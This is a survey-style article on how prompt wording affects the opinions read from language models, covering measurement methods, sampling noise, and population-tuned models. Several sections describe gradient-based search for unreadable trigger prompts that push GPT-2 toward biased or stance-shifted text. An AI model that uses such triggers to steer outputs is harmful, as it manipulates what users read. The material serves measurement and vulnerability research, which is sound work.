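# Prompt sensitivity of language model outputs: how the choice of prompt shapes the opinions a model appears to express

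## How an opinion is read from a language model

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's output changes when its prompt changes in a way that should not matter. A language model is a program that continues text by computing probabilities for what comes next, and the prompt is the text it is given to continue or answer. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving these models opinion polls, moral dilemmas and political questionnaires and treating the output as a measurement. Some wanted to know which way the model leans, others what the people who wrote its training text believe, and others how the public would answer a poll. All these measurements depend partly on the prompt. Rewording the question, reordering the answers or asking for a single letter can change the opinion the model expresses.

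### From a prompt to an answer

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce a whole answer, the software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end.

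Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the toy example "the" would come up in about a third of draws. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

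The opinion also depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its opinion is roughly a prediction of what would come next on the page. After a survey question it may produce an answer, or it may produce another survey question, because questionnaires in its training text often list one question after another. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests and behave as its developer wants, typically on examples of instructions and good responses, then on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse. Its opinions therefore also reflect the developer's choices about how an assistant should reply.

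Chat products also add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the user's text without displaying them. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The model's probabilities depend on the entire string, so a researcher who sends only the question through a developer interface is using a different prompt from a user who types the same question into the app.

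### The agreement rate

Take the statement "Cities should ban private cars from their centres." The stance of a text is the position it takes on a statement: agree, disagree or neither. Write x for a prompt and y for an output sampled after it. The agreement rate for x is then

A(x) = the probability that y has the stance "agree", given the prompt x.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, formalized this for moral dilemmas with two possible actions. Their "action likelihood" is the total probability of all token sequences that express a preference for a given action, in any wording. There are too many such sequences to list, so they estimate the total by sampling outputs, matching each to an action, and taking the fraction that favor the given action. If 60 of 100 sampled answers agree with the car ban, the estimated rate is 0.60, with a standard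 error of about 0.05.

A statement such as "The model agrees 60% of the time" is incomplete without the prompt, just as a boiling point is incomplete without a pressure. The statement should also include the sampling temperature and the exact model version. Researchers usually report those two, but they are less reliable about printing the full prompt.

Averaging over many prompts makes the result depend on a list of prompts and their weights instead of on a single prompt x. Scherrer and colleagues averaged over six forms of each question. They used three prompt templates, which are fixed frames with slots for the scenario and the actions, and ran each template with the two actions in both orders. They gave every form equal weight and acknowledge that this was a choice. A natural set of weights would require a model of how typical users ask questions, which they did not have, and different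 weights can lead to different conclusions.

### Option probabilities, forced choices and free text

Researchers have read opinions in three main ways. The table puts one invented question into each form, with invented results.

| Method | Prompt | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities | "Should cities ban private cars from their centres? A. Yes. B. No. Answer:" | Next-token probabilities: A 0.36, B 0.24, all other tokens 0.40. Rescaled to the two letters: 60% yes |
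| Forced choice | "Should cities ban private cars from their centres? Reply with Yes or No only." | One output: "Yes" |
| Free text | "What do you think about banning private cars from city centres?" | 100 outputs, of which a classifier labels 45 agree, 15 disagree and 40 neither: agreement rate 0.45 |

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example of the first method. The researchers put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's US surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Each prompt ended where the answer's letter should come next. The researchers converted the log probability of each letter to a probability, then scaled the results to sum to one. They left the "Refused" option out of this calculation and computed its share separately. Where a company's interface did not return a letter's probability,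 they used the highest value it could have had.

This method is efficient because a single run of the model gives a full distribution over the answers, without random draws. It also suits base models, which follow instructions poorly and may never produce a clean answer; *Look at the Text* (2024) gives this as the reason earlier researchers ranked options by probability. The drawback is that rescaling hides the probability that went to other tokens. In the invented example, 40% of it went to tokens that are neither A nor B. Santurkar and colleagues found that in their data the letters held at least 30% of the probability on average, and notably more in the tuned models. They considered that enough to show the distributions were not just noise. In the weakest cases, though, most of what the model might have produced could still go uncounted.

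The method has a worse problem with tuned models, because the first token of a reply may be "Sure" or the start of a refusal. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 of the Pew opinion questions to six tuned models and compared the letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the full written answer. For the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explain part of the mismatch, since the smallest model declined about half the questions, but a considerable part remained without them. When one prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method returned C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama model, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

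Those models are now outdated, and first-token reading is impractical for many current ones. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users can no longer switch off the model's "thinking", the reasoning text it generates before it replies, so the first token may not be part of the answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that OpenAI does not provide token probabilities for reasoning models, though the same user still got some from GPT-5.1. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists temperature among the settings that the model now ignores. First-token reading therefore remains practical mainly for models whose weights anyone can download. For the rest, researchers have to sample complete answers and count them. This is arguably the right procedure for a model that reasons first,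 because the probability of its final answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced.

A forced choice is a prompt that requires the model to pick one of the listed answers. It takes little compute and is easy to score, but a single answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give it. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.51 produces the same answer as one that gives it 0.99. Repeated sampling can reveal this difference, but it doesn't remove effects of the list itself, such as the option-order effect (the answer changes when the same options come in another order) and label bias (a preference for a label such as the letter A, whatever the option says).

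Free text is the closest of the three to what users see. The model answers in its own words, and a person or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) then labels the answer's stance. This labelling is a second source of error, sometimes a large one. Wang and colleagues hand-labelled 2,070 responses and tested several automatic methods against those labels. Simple string matching found the right option 55% of the time, a general-purpose model given four worked examples 72%, and a classifier trained on 1,000 of the labelled responses 99%. Free text also allows answers that take no side. In the invented example, 40% of answers take no side, which is the main reason the free-text rate is 0.45, compared with 0.60 for the letters. Both figures are correct, but they come from different prompts and count different things.

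### What researchers hope to learn

Some researchers want to know how a model tends to answer its users. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, chose dilemmas to resemble situations in which people ask a model for advice. The best prompts for this purpose are the ones users write, and a refusal counts as a result because a user would have received it.

Other researchers want to know the opinions of the people who wrote a body of text. *Opinion Mining Using Population-Tuned Generative Language Models* (Susaiyah, Pandya and Härmä, 2023) proposes training a model further on one group's writing, sampling many continuations of a prompt such as "apples are bigger than", and using a classifier to count what comes up more often than in a general model's continuations. The model is used only to summarise the text. A good prompt is the start of a sentence that a member of the group might plausibly have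 written.

Researchers also use language models to predict how people would answer a survey. The model acts as a simulated respondent, often with a persona prompt that tells it to answer as a described person or group. Santurkar and colleagues tried three kinds of persona prompt, including an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat, and for each question kept whichever kind came closest to the group's real answers. Their scores are therefore a best case, because someone without the survey results could not have known which kind to use.

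A number can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for another. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a tuned model in the same study, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. That figure accurately describes the model's multiple-choice output, but it is a poor estimate of what Democrats thought, because they disagreed with one another. Santurkar and colleagues use "LM opinions" as shorthand and do not claim that models have opinions of their own. Two terms from survey research help distinguish these purposes. Validity is the degree to which a measurement measures what its users say it does, and reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements agree.

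### Prompt sensitivity, sampling noise and justified changes

For two prompts x and x′ that ask the same thing, a simple measure of prompt sensitivity is the gap between their agreement rates, |A(x) − A(x′)|. The prompts may be paraphrases, meant to have the same meaning in different words, or they may differ only in layout, such as spacing, capitals and separators. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats these two kinds of variation separately in its review of earlier work. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, starts from the same standard that inputs asking the same question in different words should get consistent responses. All this assumes prompts in ordinary language that a person could plausibly write. It does not carry over easily to trigger prompts, the token strings that automatic search finds for pushing the output towards a target,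 because they are usually nonsense to a reader and so have no meaning to hold fixed.

Sampling noise is the variation between answers drawn from the same prompt, and it is easy to mistake for prompt sensitivity when samples are small. If the true rate is 0.60 under two wordings and a researcher samples 50 answers to each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points. The average absolute gap will be about 8 points, although the wording has no effect. With 1,000 answers to each, the standard error falls to about 2 points. A study that reports only absolute gaps will therefore always find some apparent sensitivity, and needs to compare those gaps with the gap between two batches of answers from one prompt. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) deals with part of this problem by pairing the scores from two prompts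 on model, language and repeat, and testing whether the signed differences average zero.

Greedy decoding removes sampling noise but not prompt sensitivity, which it can exaggerate or hide. For a one-token answer, a shift in the probability of "Yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the output, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves it unchanged. Consistent results across repeated runs do not rule out prompt sensitivity either. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from identical experimental data, and two similarly worded prompts led to different selections even where each prompt gave almost the same result on every run. The paper acknowledges that the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may have been a correct response to a different request.

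A change in a model's answer is justified when it happens because the question now means something else. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) separate such changes from the effects of the question's form. For every dilemma they collected 60 answers, using three equivalent question forms, two orders of the actions and ten repeats, and averaged them to remove the effect of form. Then they changed a morally relevant detail, such as turning anonymous hostages into "your family", and measured again. Across 22 models, most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the moral rule. The 132 people in their survey shifted in the same direction. A model that responds to family ties is responding to the content of the question, whether or not those ties should count for a model.

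It can be hard to tell whether two prompts ask the same thing. "Ban private cars" and "keep private cars out" describe much the same policy, but the first sounds harsher, and a person might reasonably answer the two differently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that human respondents also react to the format of a question and the order of its options. The researcher has to decide whether to treat two prompts as equivalent, preferably before looking at the answers.

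## Readable prompts and prompts found by automatic search

A person could have typed any of the example prompts so far. Trigger prompts, which a program finds by search, are usually strings of word fragments and punctuation. Susaiyah and colleagues, who used language models to mine a population's opinions, chose "clear and readable prompts" to imitate realistic use, and contrasted them with the "non-readable template prompts" in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020).

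That description is easy to misread, because researchers use "template" in two senses. Usually it means a frame with slots, like those of Scherrer and colleagues. The frames of Sheng and colleagues, such as "The woman was described as", are readable templates in this sense. The only unreadable part is the trigger, a short prefix that the search finds and the researchers put in front of the frame. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, use "template" more broadly, for any token sequence that a person or an algorithm produces for a task. A string found by search is a template in that sense, which may be what Susaiyah and colleagues meant. Readable frames are not necessarily neutral. *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* (2022) reports that models' certainty about the next word varied greatly from one readable template to another.

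### How the search works

Sheng and colleagues worked mainly with the smallest version of GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. They looked for triggers that would change how the model's text portrayed a named group, and compared groups in pairs: man and woman, Black person and White person, gay person and straight person.

The search needs examples of the output it should make more likely. The researchers had 302 labelled continuations: 117 negative ones, such as "a thief", 93 neutral and 92 positive. For a trigger t, a group d and a label r, they defined a score:

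F(r, d) = the sum of log P(y | t, x) over frames x that name group d and continuations y with label r.

The score rises when the trigger makes those continuations more probable. To make text about group 1 more negative and text about group 2 more positive, the search maximizes

F(negative, 1) + F(positive, 2) − F(positive, 1) − F(negative, 2).

Swapping the two groups reverses the direction of the bias. A separate objective meant to reduce bias rewards neutral and positive continuations and penalizes negative ones for both groups. It has no term for the gap between the groups, so it can narrow the gap only indirectly.

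With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^28 possible strings of six tokens, far too many to try. The algorithm therefore starts from a placeholder, such as "the" repeated six times, and changes one token at a time. The model represents each token as a vector of numbers. The gradient, the rate at which the objective changes as that vector changes, gives a quick estimate of how much each replacement would help. The algorithm tests the most promising candidates, keeps the best one and moves to the next position. It stops when no single replacement improves the objective. The search took one to two hours on one graphics card.

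The objective doesn't reward grammar or sense, so the triggers come out as nonsense. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so researchers can't run it directly on a model that a company offers only through a text interface. They can, however, find triggers on another model and try them there.

### Regard and the four conditions

Sheng and colleagues measured regard, the social perception of a person or group that a text conveys, rather than sentiment, the text's positive or negative tone. A sentiment score could misrepresent the regard in two of their examples. "[PERSON] was a pimp and her friend was happy" mentions a happy friend but conveys negative regard for the person. "[PERSON], known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but conveys positive regard.

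They generated text under four conditions: the readable frame alone, and the frame with a trigger meant to reduce bias, to increase the bias the model already showed, or to reverse it. Each group had 1,000 samples per condition. They then labeled the regard in each text as negative, neutral or positive by a vote of three classifiers.

For every pair of groups, the bias-reducing trigger made the gap in negative regard smaller than with the frame alone. Other triggers amplified the original bias or reversed it, so that the group the model had treated better got the more negative text. The size of the effect varied a lot between pairs. The text stayed fluent. For the race pair, human raters rated its grammar between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 with or without a trigger.

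The regard labels are less certain. The classifier had 80% accuracy on its test set, and its average scores correlated at 0.69 with those of human annotators, who read about a tenth of the samples. That is good enough to support the large reversals, but the labels are less reliable for small gaps between groups, especially if the classifier makes different mistakes about different groups.

The results are also hard to interpret because the triggers changed the subject of the text as well as its regard. A trigger with words about international relations led to text about diplomats and terrorists, and one with words about video games led to text about games. The trigger that reduced the racial gap contained words about photography and nature, and so did the text that followed it. The model may have written more kindly about both groups partly because it was writing about photography. If so,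 its tendencies on other subjects would be unchanged and would return when someone removed the trigger.

A further test used DialoGPT, a chat model from the same period, and replaced the group labels with first names. The researchers asked the model questions such as what a named person was known for. Without a trigger, average regard was 0.30 for popular Black names and 0.37 for popular White names. With a bias-reducing trigger, the averages were 0.53 and 0.52. The effect held for names that the search had not used (0.53 and 0.51). The trigger raised regard for both groups by more than it narrowed the gap between them.

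### Triggers aimed at a stance

In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, Heidenreich and Williams (2021) applied the same kind of search to stance (agreement or disagreement with a statement) rather than regard for a group. They also used small GPT-2. Their topics were vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the flat Earth and the PizzaGate conspiracy theory. For each topic they wrote three sets of target sentences, one supporting the statement, one opposing it and one mixing the two. They searched for 50 triggers per set and sampled 20 texts after each trigger.

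The model was easy to steer onto a broad topic. On average, 73% to 88% of the texts were about vaccines or climate change as intended, and the best triggers reached 100%. Steering it onto the flat Earth was harder, with an average of 6% to 19% of texts on topic.

Controlling the stance was harder still. Text about climate change tended to support the view that humans cause it, even when the search had aimed for the opposite. Text about vaccines tended to oppose them whichever side the search had targeted. On average, searching for the opposite stance weakened these tendencies but did not reverse them. In the climate experiment, the best trigger for producing supporting text came from a search for opposing text. For the two fringe topics, the stance changed with the target, but so few texts were on topic that Heidenreich and Williams warn against broad conclusions.

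These tendencies may partly reflect GPT-2's own opinions persisting despite the attack, but they could also come from the words in the triggers. The experiment had no readable question about vaccines or the climate as a baseline, so it can't separate the two explanations. A trigger full of terms from one side's literature could lead the model to produce that side's arguments, whatever output the search was optimizing for.

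### Why nonsense can work

On some tasks, a language model responds better to gibberish than to English, even though it was trained to imitate ordinary text. Kervadec and colleagues tested two sizes of OPT, a family of base models from 2022, on factual relations such as which continent a place belongs to. They compared human-written prompts, token strings found by search, and continuous prompts, which are vectors tuned directly inside the model that need not match any word. The larger model's accuracy was 28.8% with human-written prompts, 46.1% with strings found by search, and 58.0% with continuous prompts.

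The searched strings were extremely improbable as text. Their perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is for a model, was about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts. They also activated different parts of the network. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same type and only 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to well-formed words, while many of those typical of searched strings responded to computer code and symbols. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain this difference. The gap between human prompts and searched strings was smaller in the larger model, but it remains in later models. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) could still clearly separate the two using a small subset of activations.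 They also found that searched prompts consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rarer in the training data.

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examines "evil twins" token by token. These are unreadable prompts that produce much the same output as readable ones. The main experiment used 208 ten-token prompts found by automatic search. Each made Pythia-6.9B, an open base model, produce exactly the continuation it gave to a passage from Wikipedia.

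The last token mattered most. Deleting or replacing it almost always wrecked the output, and it often led naturally into the first word of the continuation. About 73% of the prompts contained at least one token that the researchers could delete with no effect. These tokens probably exist because the search has to fill a fixed number of places. Of the remaining tokens, some were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords loosely related to the output. The keywords kept some of their ordinary meaning. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada.

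Ordinary sentences behaved similarly. More than 99% of the original Wikipedia passages could be shortened without changing the continuation, with an average of 24 of 39 tokens removed. The model's output therefore didn't depend on much of the grammar in normal text, and a search can exploit this by keeping only the tokens that affect the output. Word order still matters, since shuffling the tokens destroyed the output for both types of prompt. The result for deletable tokens may not fully apply to chat models, because in the one instruction-tuned model tested, only 27% of searched prompts had a token that could be removed.

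This fits the results for the bias triggers. In those prompts, the trigger comes first and the readable frame comes last, so ordinary English occupies the influential final position. The trigger has to affect the output from an earlier position, and a natural way to do that is with keywords that set the topic.

### Searching for readable prompts

Automatic search can find readable prompts. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) found that prompts searched for on GPT-J were more natural than those searched for on GPT-2, a smaller model, although the search objective did not reward naturalness. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, introduced FluentPrompt, which adds a second term to the objective so that it rewards prompts that are themselves probable text, as well as correct answers. FluentPrompt also uses random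 noise, which shrinks as the search proceeds, to help find a variety of prompts rather than just one.

The paper tests the method on a large version of GPT-2 with three classification tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the best example the paper prints for each type of five-token prompt.

| Task | No added prompt | Unreadable searched prompt | FluentPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 66.5% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
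| Product reviews: positive or negative | 75.8% | 82.2% | 83.1% |
| News: topic | 49.7% | 69.3% | 71.1% |

Making the prompts readable barely reduced their effectiveness here. Some of the results are only loosely readable, such as a director's name followed by a film title, but a person can still see what they are about.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to prompts that were on topic and that evened out the model's prior preference between the answer words. For example, a model that leans towards "positive" before it is given the review does better after a prompt containing a word like "disappointing". This corrects a bias in a classification task, where each review has a right label. Using the same prompt to measure opinions is a problem because an opinion question has no right label. The prompt would change the agreement rate, and the researcher could not tell from the output whether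 it had removed a bias or added one.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, give a statistical account of why searches produce gibberish. A standard search looks for the question q that makes a target answer a as probable as possible, so it maximizes P(a | q). Far more strings are nonsense than sense, and some of the nonsense will score very well. Bayes' rule adds a second factor:

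P(q | a) is proportional to P(a | q) × P(q).

P(q) is the probability of the question as a piece of text, which is tiny for gibberish. BayesPrompt draws samples from this distribution rather than looking for the single best q. It starts with a question from a model trained to generate questions from answers. It then proposes small edits that replace, insert or delete tokens, and accepts or rejects each one according to how it changes the product.

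The researchers tested this on 371 factual questions with a small Llama model of one billion parameters. The sampled prompts were by far the most fluent of those compared, and they made the target answer only slightly less probable than the original human question did. A language model judge picked BayesPrompt's question as the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. Some samples are still odd, such as one for the target answer "Roger Federer" that mentioned a Wikipedia page in a question about a best men's player award in 2018.

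The missing P(q) probably explains only part of the gibberish. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues added it to an ordinary token-swapping search that started from random tokens, the results were still mostly gibberish. They became much more fluent when the search started from a readable question, so the starting point seems to matter about as much as the objective.

BayesPrompt is attractive for opinion research because it returns a range of prompts. For example, given an answer that supports a car ban, it could in principle show which plausible questions tend to lead to that answer. So far, the BayesPrompt paper tests the method only on facts.

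### What each kind of prompt can measure

Testing a readable prompt estimates the agreement rate A(x) at a prompt x that somebody might use, while a trigger search looks for the highest value of A over all possible strings. Suppose a model agrees with the car ban 60% of the time after a plain question, and a search finds a trigger that raises this to 97%. The trigger shows that the model can be pushed to at least 97%, but not how often users will see agreement, because users don't type triggers by accident. A failed search is not evidence of safety either, since a better algorithm might have succeeded. Sheng and colleagues make the same point by calling their triggers a lower bound on the model's vulnerability.

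A trigger is therefore useful for security and for finding out what associations a model contains, but not for finding out which way the model is biased. GPT-2 produced text biased in either direction, depending on what the researchers set the search to maximize. The evidence about its existing bias came from the condition without a trigger, which used only the readable frames.

*Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models* (Tian, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) argues for using tuned vectors because people who write prompts have their own biases, which can affect the wording they choose. The researchers tuned prompts on sentiment classification and then compared the models' errors on sentences about different groups. Nearly all the models wrongly classed sentences about gay people as negative more often than average, whichever of two datasets was used for tuning. The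 results for age were less consistent, as old people came out slightly worse than average on this measure with one dataset and slightly better with the other. Tuning removes the choice of wording, but researchers still have to choose the training data, and readers can't check a vector for slant as they can a sentence.

Searched prompts also make it hard to compare models. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, searched for factual prompts on 15 older models and then tested each model's prompts on the others. On the model used for the search, searched prompts averaged 32.6%, compared with 22.0% for manual ones. On other models, they usually did worse. Prompts found on one version of BERT scored 50.1% on that model but 4.7% on small GPT-2, where prompts found on small GPT-2 itself scored 11.4%. If two models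 express different opinions in response to the same searched prompt, the reason might only be that the prompt works better on one of them.

A direct comparison would ask one model the same opinion question twice, once with a readable prefix and once with a searched prefix, both designed to produce the same stance, and compare the agreement rates. Neither Sheng and colleagues nor Susaiyah and colleagues did this, and no published study appears to have done it since. The condition without a trigger has no prefix, so it can't show how well a readable one would work. An instruction such as "Write something respectful about this person" might have changed the output as much as the trigger did, or more.

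In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary requests, sampled 100 answers to each from the chat model Vicuna, and searched for strings that made those answers as probable as possible. For comparison, they gave GPT-4 the answers and had it generate a readable prompt that could have produced them. In 92% of cases, a search that started from GPT-4's prompt produced a string that matched the original request more closely than GPT-4's prompt did.

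One of the requests was "Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI." GPT-4's guess was a sensible paraphrase that asked what issues the use of AI might cause. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures mismatch as the average drop in an answer's log probability when the new prompt replaces the original. It was 14.0 for the paraphrase and 4.3 for the garbled string, so a typical answer to the original request became about a million times less probable after the paraphrase, but only about 70 times less probable after the garbled string. These are probabilities of whole answers, word for word, so a change of format or opening phrase can produce a large divergence. They do not measure whether either prompt changed the opinion in the answer.

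## Recovering known opinions from models trained on a population's text

To test whether a prompt brings out the right opinion, researchers need to know that opinion already. One approach is to fine-tune a model (train it further) on the writing of a group whose views are on record, then compare the opinions in its sampled outputs with that record. If the two agree, the same procedure might answer questions that nobody has put to the group, partly replacing a poll.

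### Star ratings in restaurant reviews

Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022), in *Polling Latent Opinions*, tried this with Yelp, a website where customers review businesses and rate them from one to five stars. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 50,000 reviews of American-style restaurants. Each review began with the word "review:" and ended with the number of stars, so the researchers could prompt the model with "review:" alone and read a rating at the end of each output. They generated 10,000 reviews, of which 9,228 were short enough to reach a rating. The distribution of these ratings had a correlation of 99.6% with the distribution in real reviews.

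For comparison, the researchers prompted the untuned GPT-2 with a longer sentence introducing a typical Yelp review of an American-style restaurant, and the correlation was 47.86%. The model and the prompt changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The scoring changed too, because the untuned model sometimes rated restaurants out of ten and they had to convert the scores. Both correlations were calculated from only five numbers, the shares of the five ratings, so a correlation of 48% could easily be due to chance.

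A model can also get the ratings right without learning anything about food or service. In a separate experiment, Feldman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on lines that contained only star ratings and vote counts, and 50,000 lines were enough for a correlation of 0.96. In the main experiment, the text of the generated reviews was less accurate than the ratings. A sentiment classifier labeled 75% of the generated reviews positive, compared with 66% of real reviews.

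More specific prompts gave worse results. Of the 75 real reviews that contained "no vegetarian options", 45 gave one or two stars. When the researchers used the phrase as a prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote mostly positive reviews, and the correlation with the real ratings was −63%, although it had been nearly perfect with another prompt. Training on equal numbers of reviews for each rating didn't solve this. To get mostly one-star reviews, the researchers had to start the prompt with three sentences saying that the place, the food and the staff were terrible. They suspect that the original GPT-2's tendency towards four-star reviews survived the fine-tuning.

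To solve this, the researchers trained five models, one for each star rating. The balance of positive and negative text then matched the real reviews almost exactly, with a correlation of 99.97%. This close match is largely to be expected, because the researchers had sorted the reviews by opinion before training, and a model trained only on one-star reviews will be negative after nearly any prompt. Someone who wanted to work out what customers in general think of a restaurant with no vegetarian options would still have to know how many one-star and five-star reviewers raise the subject, which is part of what a poll is meant to find out.

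### A phrase removed from the training text

A substitute for polls would be most useful for questions that the existing text doesn't answer. Feldman and colleagues simulated such a question by removing every review with the phrase "vegetarian options" and retraining the models. They then prompted the models with "no", "some", "several" and "many vegetarian options" and measured how much of the generated text was positive. For comparison, about 40% of the 97 real three-star reviews that used those phrases were positive.

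The error was 3.88% for the model trained without the phrase and 1.89% for the one trained with it. Random samples of 26, 18 and 8 real reviews did worse, with average errors of 9.16%, 11.78% and 20.01%. (The error combines the gaps in the positive and negative shares, so it is about 1.4 times the gap in the positive share alone.)

The errors for the real samples are about what chance would produce at that size. The generated samples had 1,000 reviews each, so they had very little sampling noise. A large, slightly biased sample was therefore more accurate than a tiny unbiased one, which is useful when relevant texts are rare. But 97 reviews is also a small sample, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish 1.89% from 3.88%.

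It also lacks an important control, the share of positive text in three-star reviews generally. If that share is also near 40%, a model whose output had nothing to do with vegetarian food would have passed. The training text probably covered the subject anyway, since reviews that mentioned a veggie burger or a vegetarian menu could stay in it.

### Praise for companies, criticism for cities

Susaiyah and colleagues planted an opinion in the training text, so that they knew exactly what the model should reproduce. Their method compares the outputs of two models for the same prompt:

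D[G_A(x), G_B(x)]

Here G_A(x) is the text that a model trained on population A's writing produces after the prompt x, G_B(x) is the same for population B, and D measures the difference between them. If B is the general population, anything that A's model mentions more often by at least a chosen threshold counts as one of A's opinions. This reasoning treats a model as having a language part that all populations share and an opinion part that differs, so comparing two models should cancel the language and leave the opinions. The paper assumes this separation for the purpose of discussion and doesn't test it directly.

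For the experiment, they rewrote a dataset of about 300,000 restaurant reviews, replacing dishes that reviewers praised with the names of large companies and dishes that reviewers criticized with the names of American cities. One altered sentence was "The Altoona was dry." They then fine-tuned three small base models (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), keeping a fifth of the names out of the training text. The table gives the results for OPT, with 1,000 outputs per prompt.

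| Prompt | Mentions of cities | Mentions of companies | Share matching the planted opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it is really bad" | 759 | 29 | 96.3% |
| "that makes me sick" | 367 | 68 | 84.4% |
| "awful stuff" | 541 | 139 | 79.6% |
| "it is so delicious" | 94 | 335 | 78.1% |
| "I like very much" | 121 | 250 | 67.4% |
| "we just love" | 142 | 292 | 67.3% |

In the training text, every rewritten compliment was about a company and every rewritten complaint was about a city, so a perfect result would have been 100% in every row. All six prompts recovered the direction of the planted opinion, but the results ranged from 67% to 96%. A researcher who used only "I like very much" would have concluded that cities received a third of the praise.

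The prompt's polarity also affects what the results mean. "It is really bad" fixes the sentiment in advance, so it measures which things the model names next, not how likely the model is to criticize a city. Suppose a group writes 900 posts about cities, of which 300 are negative, and 100 posts about companies, of which 90 are negative. After a negative prompt, a model that reproduced these posts perfectly would name a city 77% of the time, even though only a third of the group's posts about cities are negative, compared with 90% of its posts about companies.

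In a further experiment, Susaiyah and colleagues varied the strength of the planted opinion from 0% to 100% and measured the sentiment of generated text about each kind of name. As the percentage rose, text about companies should have become more positive and text about cities more negative. These are the correlations between the planted percentage and the sentiment:

| Model | Cities in the training text | Cities left out | Companies in the training text | Companies left out |
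|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.91 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.89 |
| GPT-Neo | −0.76 | +0.72 | +0.91 | +0.88 |
| OPT | −0.87 | +0.49 | +0.99 | +0.79 |

For cities left out of the training text, the correlation has the wrong sign in all three models. The paper suggests that city and company names were unevenly represented and that the base model may have known little about many of the cities. It also tests a few unseen names as prompts, with the opinion planted at full strength. All six companies came out more positive than in the generic model, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Three of the six cities came out more positive and three more negative. Perhaps the models treated an unfamiliar place name much like a company name. The method failed for cities the group hadn't written about, and unmentioned subjects are where it would be most useful.

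The paper then applies the method to real texts: Plato's works, the Bible, the Bhagavad Gita and European Parliament debates from 1999 to 2014. The prompts included "I believe in" and "I do not trust in". The model tuned on the debates produced more positive text about the earth than generic GPT-2 did, which the paper partly attributes to discussions of climate change. The Plato model produced more positive text about children.

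An automated search for such patterns returned 11,960 statistically significant statements out of 20,000 possible ones. The researchers did not validate them. The significance tests do little to validate them either, because a model can generate as much text as a researcher wants, and with enough text almost any difference between two models becomes significant. A significant result is evidence that the Plato model writes differently about children, but it doesn't establish what Plato himself thought about them.

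### What subtracting a generic model removes

Susaiyah and colleagues subtract the generic model's results to remove opinions that were there before the fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that complex biases may get through. A simplified sum shows one reason. Suppose the generic model's agreement rate is b + e_T(x), where b is its general tendency and e_T(x) is the effect of the prompt. The tuned model's rate is b + o + e_A(x), where o is the group's opinion. The difference between them is

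o + e_A(x) − e_T(x).

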